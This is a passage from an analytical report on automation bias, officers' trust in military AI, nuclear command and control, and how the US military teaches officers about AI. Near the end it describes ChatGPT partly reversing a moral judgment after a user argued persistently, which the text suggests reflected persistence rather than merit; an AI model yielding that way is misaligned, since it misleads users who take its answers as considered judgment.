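The table uses the word "possible" because one mistake does not show a bias. Suppose a program identifies 95 of every 100 aircraft correctly, an officer working alone identifies 80, and the officer cannot tell which five the program got wrong. The officer does best by following the program every time, and the five resulting mistakes are not automation bias. A mistake would be automation bias if the officer could have seen the aircraft clearly but did not look.

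A system can be much less accurate in the conditions at hand than its test results suggest. In the earlier example, only about one alarm in 100 from a very accurate sensor was real, so an officer who doubts such an alarm is not averse to algorithms. The two possible errors also have different consequences. Accepting a false warning could help to start a nuclear war. If an officer rejects a true one, the United States might lose its silo-based missiles but probably not its submarines. An officer can therefore judge the odds correctly and still want more evidence before accepting a warning than before dismissing it.

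Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). A warning crew would make an error of omission if a filter discarded the track of a real missile and nobody looked at the raw data.

### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot accidents

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Some people cite the disaster as an example of the danger of automation, because the crew depended on a computerised combat system, Aegis, in a fight that left them little time to think. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite it as an example of too little trust in a machine. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme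 stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

The shootdown belongs in the top right of the table on that account and in the bottom left on the other. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the machine's advice. A combat system gives its crew many separate pieces of information, and the crew can misread a correct one without deciding to trust or distrust the computer.

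Two accidents in 2003 look more like cases of too much trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how failures in the Patriot air-defence missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. People also made mistakes, but the first error was in an automated aid, and the operators' established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. If Kahn and colleagues are right about the cause of the Vincennes disaster, a commander who responded to the Patriot accidents by teaching crews to doubt their computers might make a similar disaster more likely.

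### The aircraft task

Investigators rarely know exactly what a crew was thinking, so Horowitz and Kahn designed a task with a known right answer. In 2022 they gave it to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right.

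Ten real rounds followed, in which participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a "team member" usually offered its own identification. The team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

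Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

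The curve is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. It shows how often people changed their answers, but not whether the changes corrected mistakes or caused them. Also, few participants scored near the top of the index. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was 0.86.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

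| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice (easier rounds) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Did not change to the right answer on AI advice (easier rounds) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

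The switching rates in the second row come from the paper's summary tables. The rates in its text are about half as high, at 11.6 per cent for civilians and 6.5 per cent for cadets, and the paper gives no reason for the discrepancy. In both sets, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as civilians.

Kahn and colleagues measured the two kinds of error only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did. The last row gives the same comparison for rounds in which the AI was wrong, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, do not overlap. The finding is fairly solid for this task, although it rests on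 only 20 mistakes by cadets.

Kahn and colleagues call the fourth row algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets were as averse as civilians, and that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias. The counts probably don't support this. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258. If cadets had rejected right advice in 229 of those, they would have started with a wrong answer almost nine times out of ten, yet they got 77 per cent right in practice. The 229 must include many rounds in which the cadet's first answer was right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of which group was more averse or which error was more common.

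It also could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without receiving advice first.

### Whether education explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and the basics of AI. The cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index and the civilians 0.25. The cadets were also more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Among civilians, those who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed were the larger group, by 7 points.

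The cadets also paid more attention than civilians to what they were told about an adviser's testing. According to the paper's text, they changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. A calibrated officer should respond to evidence of testing, but in this experiment the label did not indicate accuracy, because the researchers had randomised whether each adviser was right.

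Being a cadet predicted fewer errors, but Kahn and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' scores on the index of AI background and how often they followed bad advice. The data therefore don't directly support the idea that lessons about AI caused the difference. This doesn't rule out an effect of education, because the index is crude and West Point teaches much else, including how to make decisions under pressure.

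Skill at the task is a plausible alternative explanation. Civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that most of them could barely tell the aircraft apart. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an adviser described as well tested, so much of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias among civilians may have been a sensible response to not knowing the answer. Practice scores did not significantly predict errors, and adjusting for them did not remove the gap, which counts against this explanation. But the practice test had five untimed questions, so it is a rough measure of how well someone identifies a half-hidden aircraft in ten seconds.

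The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time most students were familiar with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but people's experience of AI mistakes may well have changed. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one institution. Seventy-two per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. Cadets also expect to identify real targets one day, so they may have tried harder.

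A better test would compare cadets with other cadets. An academy could randomly assign some of them to take a course on AI errors early, then give both groups the aircraft task before the others take the course. If education was the cause, the cadets who had taken the course should follow wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often.

### Israeli and Australian experiments

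Two other experiments with military participants also did not find the deference that critics of military AI expect. In one of them, *Black Box Warfare* (2026, Journal of Conflict Resolution) tested a close replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was largest when many civilians might be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

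Preferring a human source is algorithm aversion only if the machine's information is at least as good. For decisions about nuclear use, this preference might even be welcome, because an officer reluctant to rely on the machine would ask for more evidence before recommending a strike.

The preference also disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, such explanations encouraged participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. A detailed explanation would be useful if it exposed a mistake, but if the warning were false, it could also persuade an officer to give up a justified doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

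*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee watched 12 short videos while controlling a simulated gun that protected a patrol. A stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos carried correct or incorrect labels like those that image-recognition software produces.

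Neither right nor wrong labels made a significant difference to the trainees' decisions. There were mistakes for right labels to prevent, since in one set of videos trainees made the correct decision much less often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that labels might be wrong, which probably encouraged them to rely on what they saw. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

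The trainees could look at the stranger's hands, and participants in the easier aircraft rounds could look at the wings, but a NORAD officer cannot see a missile over Siberia. The closest equivalent is a reading from a separate sensor, which also reaches the officer through a computer. People who trust their own eyes over a label may be less willing to trust one computer reading over another.

### Time pressure and long experience

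Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, think that officers in a fast war will defer to AI even if they would prefer not to. They argue that an officer who must approve more recommendations than anyone could examine will look for shortcuts, such as approving them in batches, accepting them without the required checks, or changing the system's settings so that fewer decisions need a human. All these shortcuts clear the backlog and leave a person formally in charge. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli officer who used Lavender, a system for selecting people to target in Gaza. He said he spent 20 seconds on each target and served only as "a stamp of approval".

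Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide. Drawing on later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how officers used the system to the level of confidence their commanders were willing to accept. If so, the officers may have been following a policy, and testing individuals for automation bias would not reveal the problem. Kahn and colleagues also argue more generally that an organisation's procedures can require staff to trust a system more than it deserves.

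Hill and Gerras did not run an experiment, but their argument shows a gap in the Israeli, Australian and West Point studies. Participants in those studies did not have a queue of 36,000 targets behind the one on the screen.

A nuclear warning crew may see very few serious alerts, with years of correct output between them. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Petrov had the advantage of knowing that his system was new. An officer who has watched the same software work for ten years may find it much harder to doubt. The cadets' experiment typically lasted 12 minutes, which is too short to reproduce that experience.

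### What senior officers say about AI

Cadets are years away from the posts in which officers advise on nuclear matters. Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, produced the first experimental evidence on the attitudes of more senior American officers. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at that college and the Naval War College, which prepare the people from whom the military chooses its generals and admirals. Earlier research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, but it did not cover AI.

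In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) divided military AI into four kinds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists promoted the article as *AI and the future of warfare*.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions, such as destroying an arms cache | "Centaur" | "Minotaur" |
| Strategic decisions, such as how to pursue the aims of a war | "Mosaic" | "Singleton" |

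Each officer read about one of the four kinds, or about a military AI without these details, and then rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. Trust meant believing the technology would perform as expected, and support meant approving of its use.

Officers liked singleton warfare least, with trust 18.8 per cent lower and support 18.3 per cent lower than in the group that read no details. For mosaic warfare, in which people oversee AI that helps with strategy, trust was 10.5 per cent lower than in that group. Minotaur warfare, in which machines supervise tactical combat, received the most support of the four, significantly more than officers' trust in it.

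Lushenko calls this gap a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they would not choose. They may also expect machines to find and strike targets faster than an enemy can. Supporting something one does not trust can be rational. An officer who thinks China will build such weapons may want the United States to build them too, while doubting they will work well. In the survey, officers who thought other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow did tend to trust it more.

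Officers with more education trusted military AI less. Without knowing how accurate each system was, nobody can say whether the doubtful officers or the trusting ones were better calibrated.

### Which features raise or lower trust

In a second survey at the same colleges that month, Lushenko varied nine features of an imaginary system for a large war against an equally strong enemy. The features were its platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian casualties it caused, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, how it was regulated and which other countries used it. Nearly 100 officers each rated nine random combinations, for a total of more than 800 ratings. Lushenko (2026) reports the effects in *AI, trust, and the war room* on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

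| Change to the system | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian casualties at the highest level instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 |
| Fully autonomous instead of sharing control with people | −0.09 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Used to collect intelligence instead of for strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

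The platform made no clear difference, and neither did adoption by China or Russia. Officers trusted a system less if it was either fully autonomous or operated entirely by hand. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Yet fully autonomous systems still scored 0.59 on average, slightly on the trusting side of the midpoint.

The large effect of civilian casualties suggests that the survey measured more than confidence in performance. A missile that reliably destroys its target and kills many civilians has performed as expected, and officers may have lowered their ratings because they disapproved of the result. Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, but the scenarios described a new technology used by Army forces, often for tasks such as strikes or relaying communications. No scenario involved weighing a machine's advice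 about whether to escalate a war. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis, and proposes that other researchers write scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

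That seems to conflict with the results from West Point, where cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, but the findings can both be true. The two surveys tested cadets from different programmes against different comparison groups, and what people say about a hypothetical weapon may not predict whether they change their minds about a particular aircraft. Neither study measured both stated trust and response to advice in the same people, so it is unknown whether officers who express little trust in AI are better at catching its mistakes.

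### Whether officers would accept nuclear automation they distrust

Near the end of the 2023 article, Lushenko asked whether officers might support automating nuclear command and control, or delegating it in advance to AI at the tactical level, even if they did not trust the AI. The idea combined two findings. Officers had supported machine-supervised tactical warfare more than they trusted it, and wargames like those described earlier had shown that cyber threats can push players towards automating decisions and delegating them in advance. Lushenko conceded that the conclusion "may seem outlandish" and said the question needed far more testing.

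The survey comes nowhere near answering the question. Its scenarios did not mention nuclear weapons, which Lushenko's 2024 article lists among the subjects for further study. The officers were a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach, and do not represent the American military. He describes them as experts in targeting, many of whom had made decisions about drones in combat, but this description does not show whether they had experience of nuclear operations.

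The choice of category matters even more. A decision to use nuclear weapons would affect the aims and outcome of the whole war, even if the target was a single tank column. That makes automated launch closer to singleton warfare, which officers trusted and supported least, than to tactical systems under machine supervision, which they supported most. The question assumes that officers would see an automated nuclear weapon as a tactical system. If they saw it as singleton warfare instead, the same data suggest that they would resist it.

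The second survey also suggests resistance, since officers' trust fell when a system was autonomous and caused many civilian casualties. One officer distrusted any system that could cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save no more than two soldiers, and a nuclear weapon could kill far more. But this survey measured only trust, and Lushenko worries that officers may support systems they do not trust.

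Approving of a technology in a questionnaire is also different from helping to build it, certifying it or obeying an order to switch it on. American officers could not adopt automated launch on their own authority, but their advice and test results would influence a president who was considering it.

Researchers could test the question much more directly by asking officers with nuclear experience to imagine that an enemy is about to cut the president's communications. They would tell some officers that launch authority will pass to a human commander and others that it will pass to a machine. Each officer would rate trust and support separately and say whether they would advise the president to approve the plan. If support for the machine stayed high while trust in it was low, that would be some evidence for Lushenko's worry.

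## How officers are now prepared for nuclear duty and for AI

American officers mostly learn about nuclear weapons and AI in different places. Launch crews train at a missile school and then on their bases, while officers learn about AI in short online courses, college electives and seminars. The Pentagon handbook's scheme, which Shanahan follows, classifies training as part of nuclear command and control, under force management, along with maintenance and logistics.

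### Launch crews, warning crews and planners

The officers in the underground launch centres are mostly lieutenants and captains. They learn the job at Vandenberg in California and then join one of three missile bases, in Montana, North Dakota or Wyoming.

A commander has to certify officers under the Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program before they can work with nuclear weapons. The commander considers their security clearance, medical record and conduct, and can suspend them later if something changes. The programme depends heavily on crew members' honesty, because they have a duty to report anything that might disqualify them.

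In early 2014 each crew member took three written tests a month of about 30 questions each and had a session in a launch simulator. The pass mark was 90 per cent.

Such tests are easier to write for launch crews than for the officers who interpret warnings, because a launch officer either checks a code correctly or does not. Warning crews rehearse with simulated attacks, such as the one on the training tape that someone loaded by mistake in 1979. An examiner can mark whether they followed procedure, but how much they should have doubted an ambiguous reading is a matter of opinion. Strike planners are even harder to test, since nobody can find out whether an option would have ended a war.

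### The Malmstrom cheating scandal

In 2013 Air Force investigators looking into drug use found answers to the monthly tests on the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Four officers were at the centre of a ring that sent answers by text message and photograph. One message included a classified answer. The phones held evidence of possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

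The number of officers implicated in cheating rose to 100, at a base with roughly 200 missile officers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). A review team had examined 88 cases by then, upholding 79 and dismissing nine. Some of the 79 officers had cheated many times, some had cheated once, and some had only known about the cheating and kept quiet.

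Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran the command responsible for the missiles, said that the officers who cheated could have passed without the answers but wanted to score 100 per cent. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said that commanders had sometimes decided promotions on test scores alone.

Perfect test scores were a poor basis for promotion. Suppose an officer has a 98 per cent chance of getting each question right. On a 30-question test, the officer will pass 99.7 per cent of the time but get a perfect score only about 55 per cent of the time. The chance of a perfect score on all three tests in a month is about one in six. If most of the crew know the material about equally well, a commander who promotes the officers with perfect records is rewarding luck or cheating.

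The evidence that the crews knew their job is fairly weak. Air Force Global Strike Command reported in January 2014 that 97 of the first 100 people retested had passed, in line with historical averages. But the Air Force had already taken the 34 officers then under suspicion off crew duty, so the retest mainly checked everyone else. Wilson also pointed out that teamwork and redundancy protect the missile force against individual mistakes. Cheating could weaken that protection, because two officers who had memorised the same leaked answers might have the same gap in their knowledge.

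Investigators also found that the demand for perfection made officers so afraid of failure that they hid their weaknesses instead of working on them, and lieutenants telephoned their squadron commanders for permission to make routine decisions. In their report, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the investigators wrote that leaders had pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" improper help. An officer who expects any admitted error to end their career also has little reason to admit that they don't understand a computer's output.

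It is unclear whether crews at the other two bases were also cheating. Wilson had every missile crew member asked about it under the reliability programme, and nobody outside Malmstrom reported any cheating. Investigators did not search phones at the other bases because they found nothing on the Malmstrom phones to implicate crews there. But dozens of people at Malmstrom had stayed silent for up to two years despite the same duty to report, so the lack of reports from the other bases is weak evidence that their crews did not cheat. Wilson thought the scandal would probably never have happened without the cheating ring's leaders, three of whom were also under investigation for drugs. His view is consistent with the findings about culture if crews cheated because they felt pressure to get perfect scores and were able to do so because the ring gave them the answers.

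The base's commander resigned and nine other leaders lost their posts, though none had taken part in the cheating. A second Air Force review, of how crews were trained and evaluated, reached much the same conclusions as the investigation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015).

Wilson announced that the monthly tests would become pass or fail, with no scores kept. He also planned to evaluate crews as the Air Force evaluates its pilots. Over a 17-month cycle, each crew would take an open-book and a closed-book test, deal with emergencies in a simulator and then work a real shift while an evaluator watched. A reporter asked what an evaluator could learn in the field when nobody can launch a missile. Wilson replied that crews make many everyday decisions worth watching, and that the simulator would cover the rest.

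Britain relies much more on watching people make decisions. Officers must pass the Submarine Command Course, known as "Perisher", before they can command any Royal Navy submarine, including those that carry Trident missiles. Candidates take charge of a submarine in demanding exercises while an experienced captain observes them, and those who fail leave the submarine service. This tests judgment better than a written paper, but it depends on one examiner's opinion and would be expensive to repeat every month.

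### Teaching about limited nuclear war

According to Lushenko, Russia's threats over Ukraine led the American military to reconsider the possibility of limited nuclear use in a war between great powers. War colleges then put new effort into teaching officers to operate during a tactical nuclear exchange. Most of their students will never work in a launch centre, but they may command conventional forces on a battlefield where someone has used a nuclear weapon, or advise leaders on whether to respond with nuclear weapons.

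Lushenko does not say what this teaching covers, so it is hard to tell whether it includes the advice these officers might receive from machines. He wanted military education to explore the use of AI in nuclear command and control, but none of the AI programmes he listed in 2023 was about that subject.

### Who has to learn about AI

In December 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to write a strategy for teaching AI to service members in "relevant occupation fields". Congress listed nine subjects, including how machine-learning systems reach decisions, their biases and their weaknesses, but left the Pentagon to decide who needed to study them. In *A DOD Education Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Williams (2020) criticized a "say-do" gap between what senior leaders said about AI and what officers were learning. At the time, the Pentagon's AI strategy neither required nor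 recommended including AI in the military's curriculum.

Much of that gap remains. On 9 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial language models. He told everyone in the department to "log in, learn it" and use it immediately. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) says the platform can handle sensitive information but not classified material. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the Air Force's Personnel Center, says free training is available but does not say it is compulsory.

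Nine days later, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) created the closest thing to a Pentagon-wide duty. It gives the Pentagon until 18 December 2026 to add AI to the cybersecurity training that all military and civilian staff must take. The new material must cover the security problems that AI creates, which might include an enemy tampering with a model. The law does not require lessons on when to doubt a model that is working normally.

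Other requirements apply to particular groups:

- All Marines, including reservists, have to complete a basic AI course by the end of 2026. It takes about 45 minutes and aims at "awareness rather than technical expertise", according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops*.
- The Pentagon is making AI a compulsory part of training for its cybersecurity workforce of about 240,000, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*.

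In December 2026, a defence intelligence training board was still working on "very basic" AI requirements, according to *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026). By then, commanders had been using AI to help choose targets in Iran for more than nine months.

### Three ways to teach AI

Academies and colleges have gone further than these short courses. In 2023, according to Lushenko, the Naval War College offered an elective called "AI for Strategic Leaders", the Naval Academy had a research group on weapons and robotics, and the Army War College had just hired a professor of data science. The Army's staff college now includes data analysis and AI in its seminars and exercises, according to Small Wars Journal. In February 2026, Army War College staff also gave Pennsylvania's National Guard a two-day course on where AI can responsibly improve staff work (Smith,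 2026, *AI education enhances workforce productivity*).

Lushenko groups such teaching into three designs. He compares their reach and depth, and covers the demands that a thread makes on time and teachers. The other entries in the last two columns are inferences from how each design works.

| Design | Reach | Depth | Cost | Expert teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lesson in an existing course ("mile wide, inch deep") | Every student | Very shallow | Low, about one class | One specialist can write it for everyone |
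| Electives ("narrower and deeper") | A few volunteers | Greatest | Moderate, and other courses lose no time | A few specialists |
| AI in every course ("golden thread") | Every student | Moderate to good, if taught well | High, because each course gives up some content | Nearly all teachers need solid knowledge of AI |

A single lesson is better than nothing only if it doesn't make students overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey gives some weak evidence of that danger. Electives probably attract officers who are already interested in AI. An officer who ignores the subject, or trusts a chatbot without thinking about it, can finish the year without taking an elective on it.

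The thread is the most promising design for nuclear questions, because a teacher could discuss machine advice in the same seminar as deterrence or crisis decision-making. It is also the most demanding for teachers. A historian who teaches the Cuban missile crisis, for example, would need to know what a modern warning system could have got wrong. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Inevitable* (2025) argues that colleges should therefore start by teaching their own staff. Lushenko found it unclear whether any existing programme was educating officers effectively.

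Lushenko proposes spreading the teaching over a career. Cadets would learn the basic concepts at an academy or in university officer training. Junior and mid-career officers would apply them in training, on deployment and at staff college. At war college, officers would consider the concepts, moral questions and practical benefits of using AI in combat. The Joint Staff directorate for training and education would coordinate the sequence. Lushenko expects the plan to take time and money and to face rivalry between the services.

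The sequence fits nuclear careers imperfectly. Launch officers do their job as lieutenants and captains, long before war college, so they would have learned little more than the basics by then. A cadet who started in 2027 would probably not reach war college until the 2040s, and the generals who would join a nuclear conference call next year have already finished it. Williams proposed a similar sequence in 2020 with an extra stage for generals and admirals, which would help to reach these senior officers.

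### Should students use AI in class?

Lushenko was concerned with what officers learn about AI, but other teachers have been arguing about how much students should use it. James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College began the dispute when he called resistance futile in *Peering into the Future of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Classroom* (Lacey, 2025). Seven months later he went further in Small Wars Journal's *Transitioning Professional Military Education to All AI* (2025), arguing that professors who limit students' use of AI will soon be guilty of malpractice.

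Lacey gave his students about four hours of instruction on AI and later asked how they were using it. Almost all used it to summarise their reading. Some asked it to attack their arguments after class or to check Lacey's claims during class, which he found annoying but useful. One student built a chain of AI agents that followed the news and suggested changes to national strategy. Other agents, made to behave like Trump, Hegseth and the secretary of state, then commented on the suggestions.

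Lacey wants AI systems to take over most of the basic teaching. Students would spend two hours a day with an AI tutor and could move on only after showing that they understood the material. They would spend the rest of the day on wargames, planning exercises and research, with professors as coaches. He cites high test scores at Alpha School, a private school in Texas that works this way, and a Harvard study in which physics students learned faster with an AI tutor. These results are encouraging for subjects with checkable answers, but they don't show whether AI improves judgment about war, where a tutor's answer may be plausible and still wrong.

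In *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, Woessner (2025) agrees that students must learn to use AI but wants colleges to assess them regularly without it. He compares this to making children learn arithmetic before they use calculators. At the Army War College, he noticed that students readily challenged their classmates but were strangely deferential to AI. Whenever students bring an AI's answer into a discussion, he wants teachers to ask them to look for missing facts and hidden assumptions in it.

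In one of his examples, Woessner asked ChatGPT about the morality of the atomic bombing of Japan. It answered that a country must obey the Geneva Convention even if its enemy murders millions of civilians. Woessner thought this was wrong, and after he argued at length, ChatGPT partly changed its answer. He concludes that a less experienced student would have accepted a disputed opinion as fact.

The example may show a different danger, which is that an officer determined to justify a nuclear strike could get ChatGPT to agree by persisting. ChatGPT may have given way because Woessner was persistent rather than because he was right. Many international lawyers would defend its first answer, and the convention that protects civilians dates from 1949, four years after the bombing.

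Lacey replies that war college students are about 40 years old, can already read and write, and know that AI makes things up. He also calls Woessner's middle way an excuse for keeping things as they are. In *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, Woessner (2026) answers that teachers must still make sure AI does not replace students' own progress in reading, writing and critical thinking. He has rejected the idea that schools must choose between banning AI and letting it do students' thinking, so the two agree on more than Lacey's tone suggests.

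Woessner and Lacey disagree about whether experienced adults defer to AI, and neither has strong evidence. Woessner relies on what he saw in class and Lacey on what students told him, and students may not notice their own deference. Lacey says critical thinking depends on a large body of knowledge against which to test assumptions. Most officers have that knowledge about conventional operations but lack it about nuclear operations, where his case for trusting their judgment is therefore weakest.

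In War on the Rocks, Benjamin Jensen proposes making the colleges smaller and more elite, with teachers who also do applied research on war. Lacey likes the research but thinks a year devoted to it would leave officers no time to gain the general knowledge they need.

### Hegseth's overhaul of the colleges

On 9 November 2026, Hegseth ordered changes to military education that could bring nuclear and AI teaching closer together. War and staff colleges must put more emphasis on strategic deterrence, military history and planning, and expanded teaching on AI is due in the 2027–28 academic year, according to Parry (2026), in *Pete Hegseth Orders Military Education Overhaul as Impeachment Looms*. Parry does not report any requirement to teach deterrence and AI together, so a college could comply by adding a separate lecture on each.

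The order also replaces tenure with renewable three-year contracts for new civilian staff, and the Pentagon wants most full-time teachers at the senior colleges to have military or defence experience. Officers fresh from command could explain how people use AI on operations. But the shorter contracts may make it harder to attract data scientists who can earn more elsewhere, and the thread design needs teachers with their knowledge.

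Every course will end with a standardised wargame or a comprehensive examination. If students have to complete it without AI, it would be the kind of checkpoint Woessner wants, although one of Lacey's students has already used AI to predict the questions in an oral examination. A wargame would show more of an officer's judgment than a written paper would. But if promotions come to depend on the results, the colleges could create the same pressure for perfect scores that led to the cheating at Malmstrom.

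## What officers working with AI in nuclear roles would need to learn

Paragraph G of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is the nearest thing to an international standard for this training. It asks states to train anyone who uses military AI, or approves its use, to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", so that they use the systems with good judgment and are less prone to automation bias. The United States drew up the declaration in 2023, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues.

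The declaration is not legally binding. In a commentary with the same title, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and that paragraph G applies to commanders as well as operators. Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon. Steene and Jenks also write that understanding a system's limits will reduce automation bias, but researchers have tested that idea, mostly on doctors, with less encouraging results.

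### Skills for each role

Published advice for nuclear decision-makers is general. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, recommends exercises in which commanders challenge the output of a simulated AI. It also calls for a culture of "AI scepticism" and for checking AI assessments against human intelligence and diplomatic considerations. The article does not test these ideas or say how training should differ between an officer who watches a radar display and one who writes strike options.

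The middle column of the table gives published recommendations. The last column is an inference from what each role involves.

| Role | Published recommendation | What people in it would need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Warning crews | Understand the system's limits and resist automation bias (Declaration, paragraph G) | Which displays share software or data, how to reach separate sensor readings, and how to report a warning as unconfirmed |
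| Planners | Challenge and refine AI output in exercises (*AI In The Line Of Fire*) | How to find the source of a claim, recover options the software left out and notice when rewording a question changes the answer |
| Launch crews | Paragraph G, if they use AI | How software could delay or misroute an order, and why a dead link is not evidence of an attack |
| Senior advisers | Check AI assessments against other evidence (*AI In The Line Of Fire*) | How to ask which evidence does not depend on the software, and how to tell a president in one sentence what nobody has confirmed |
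| Buyers and testers | Require auditable methods, defined uses, lifelong testing and a way to switch the system off (paragraphs F, H, I and J) | How to look for errors that two systems share, and how to test the software together with the crew who will use it |

Launch crews probably need the least new training, since they mainly compare codes. Officers who buy these systems may need the most, because if they accept a display that hides the separate sensor readings, warning crews will be unable to check those readings for as long as the display is in service.

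Senior advisers are easy to overlook. The declaration asks senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence AI, but Steene and Jenks point out that the paragraph on oversight does not cover the use of that AI. A general on a nuclear conference call may never touch the software, and so may not think paragraph G applies to generals, even though the general's advice could depend entirely on the software.

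### Practice with wrong advice

Officers can learn that software makes mistakes from a lecture or by experiencing a mistake in a simulator. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared the two methods with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced the aid missing faults, while the others only heard that it might fail.

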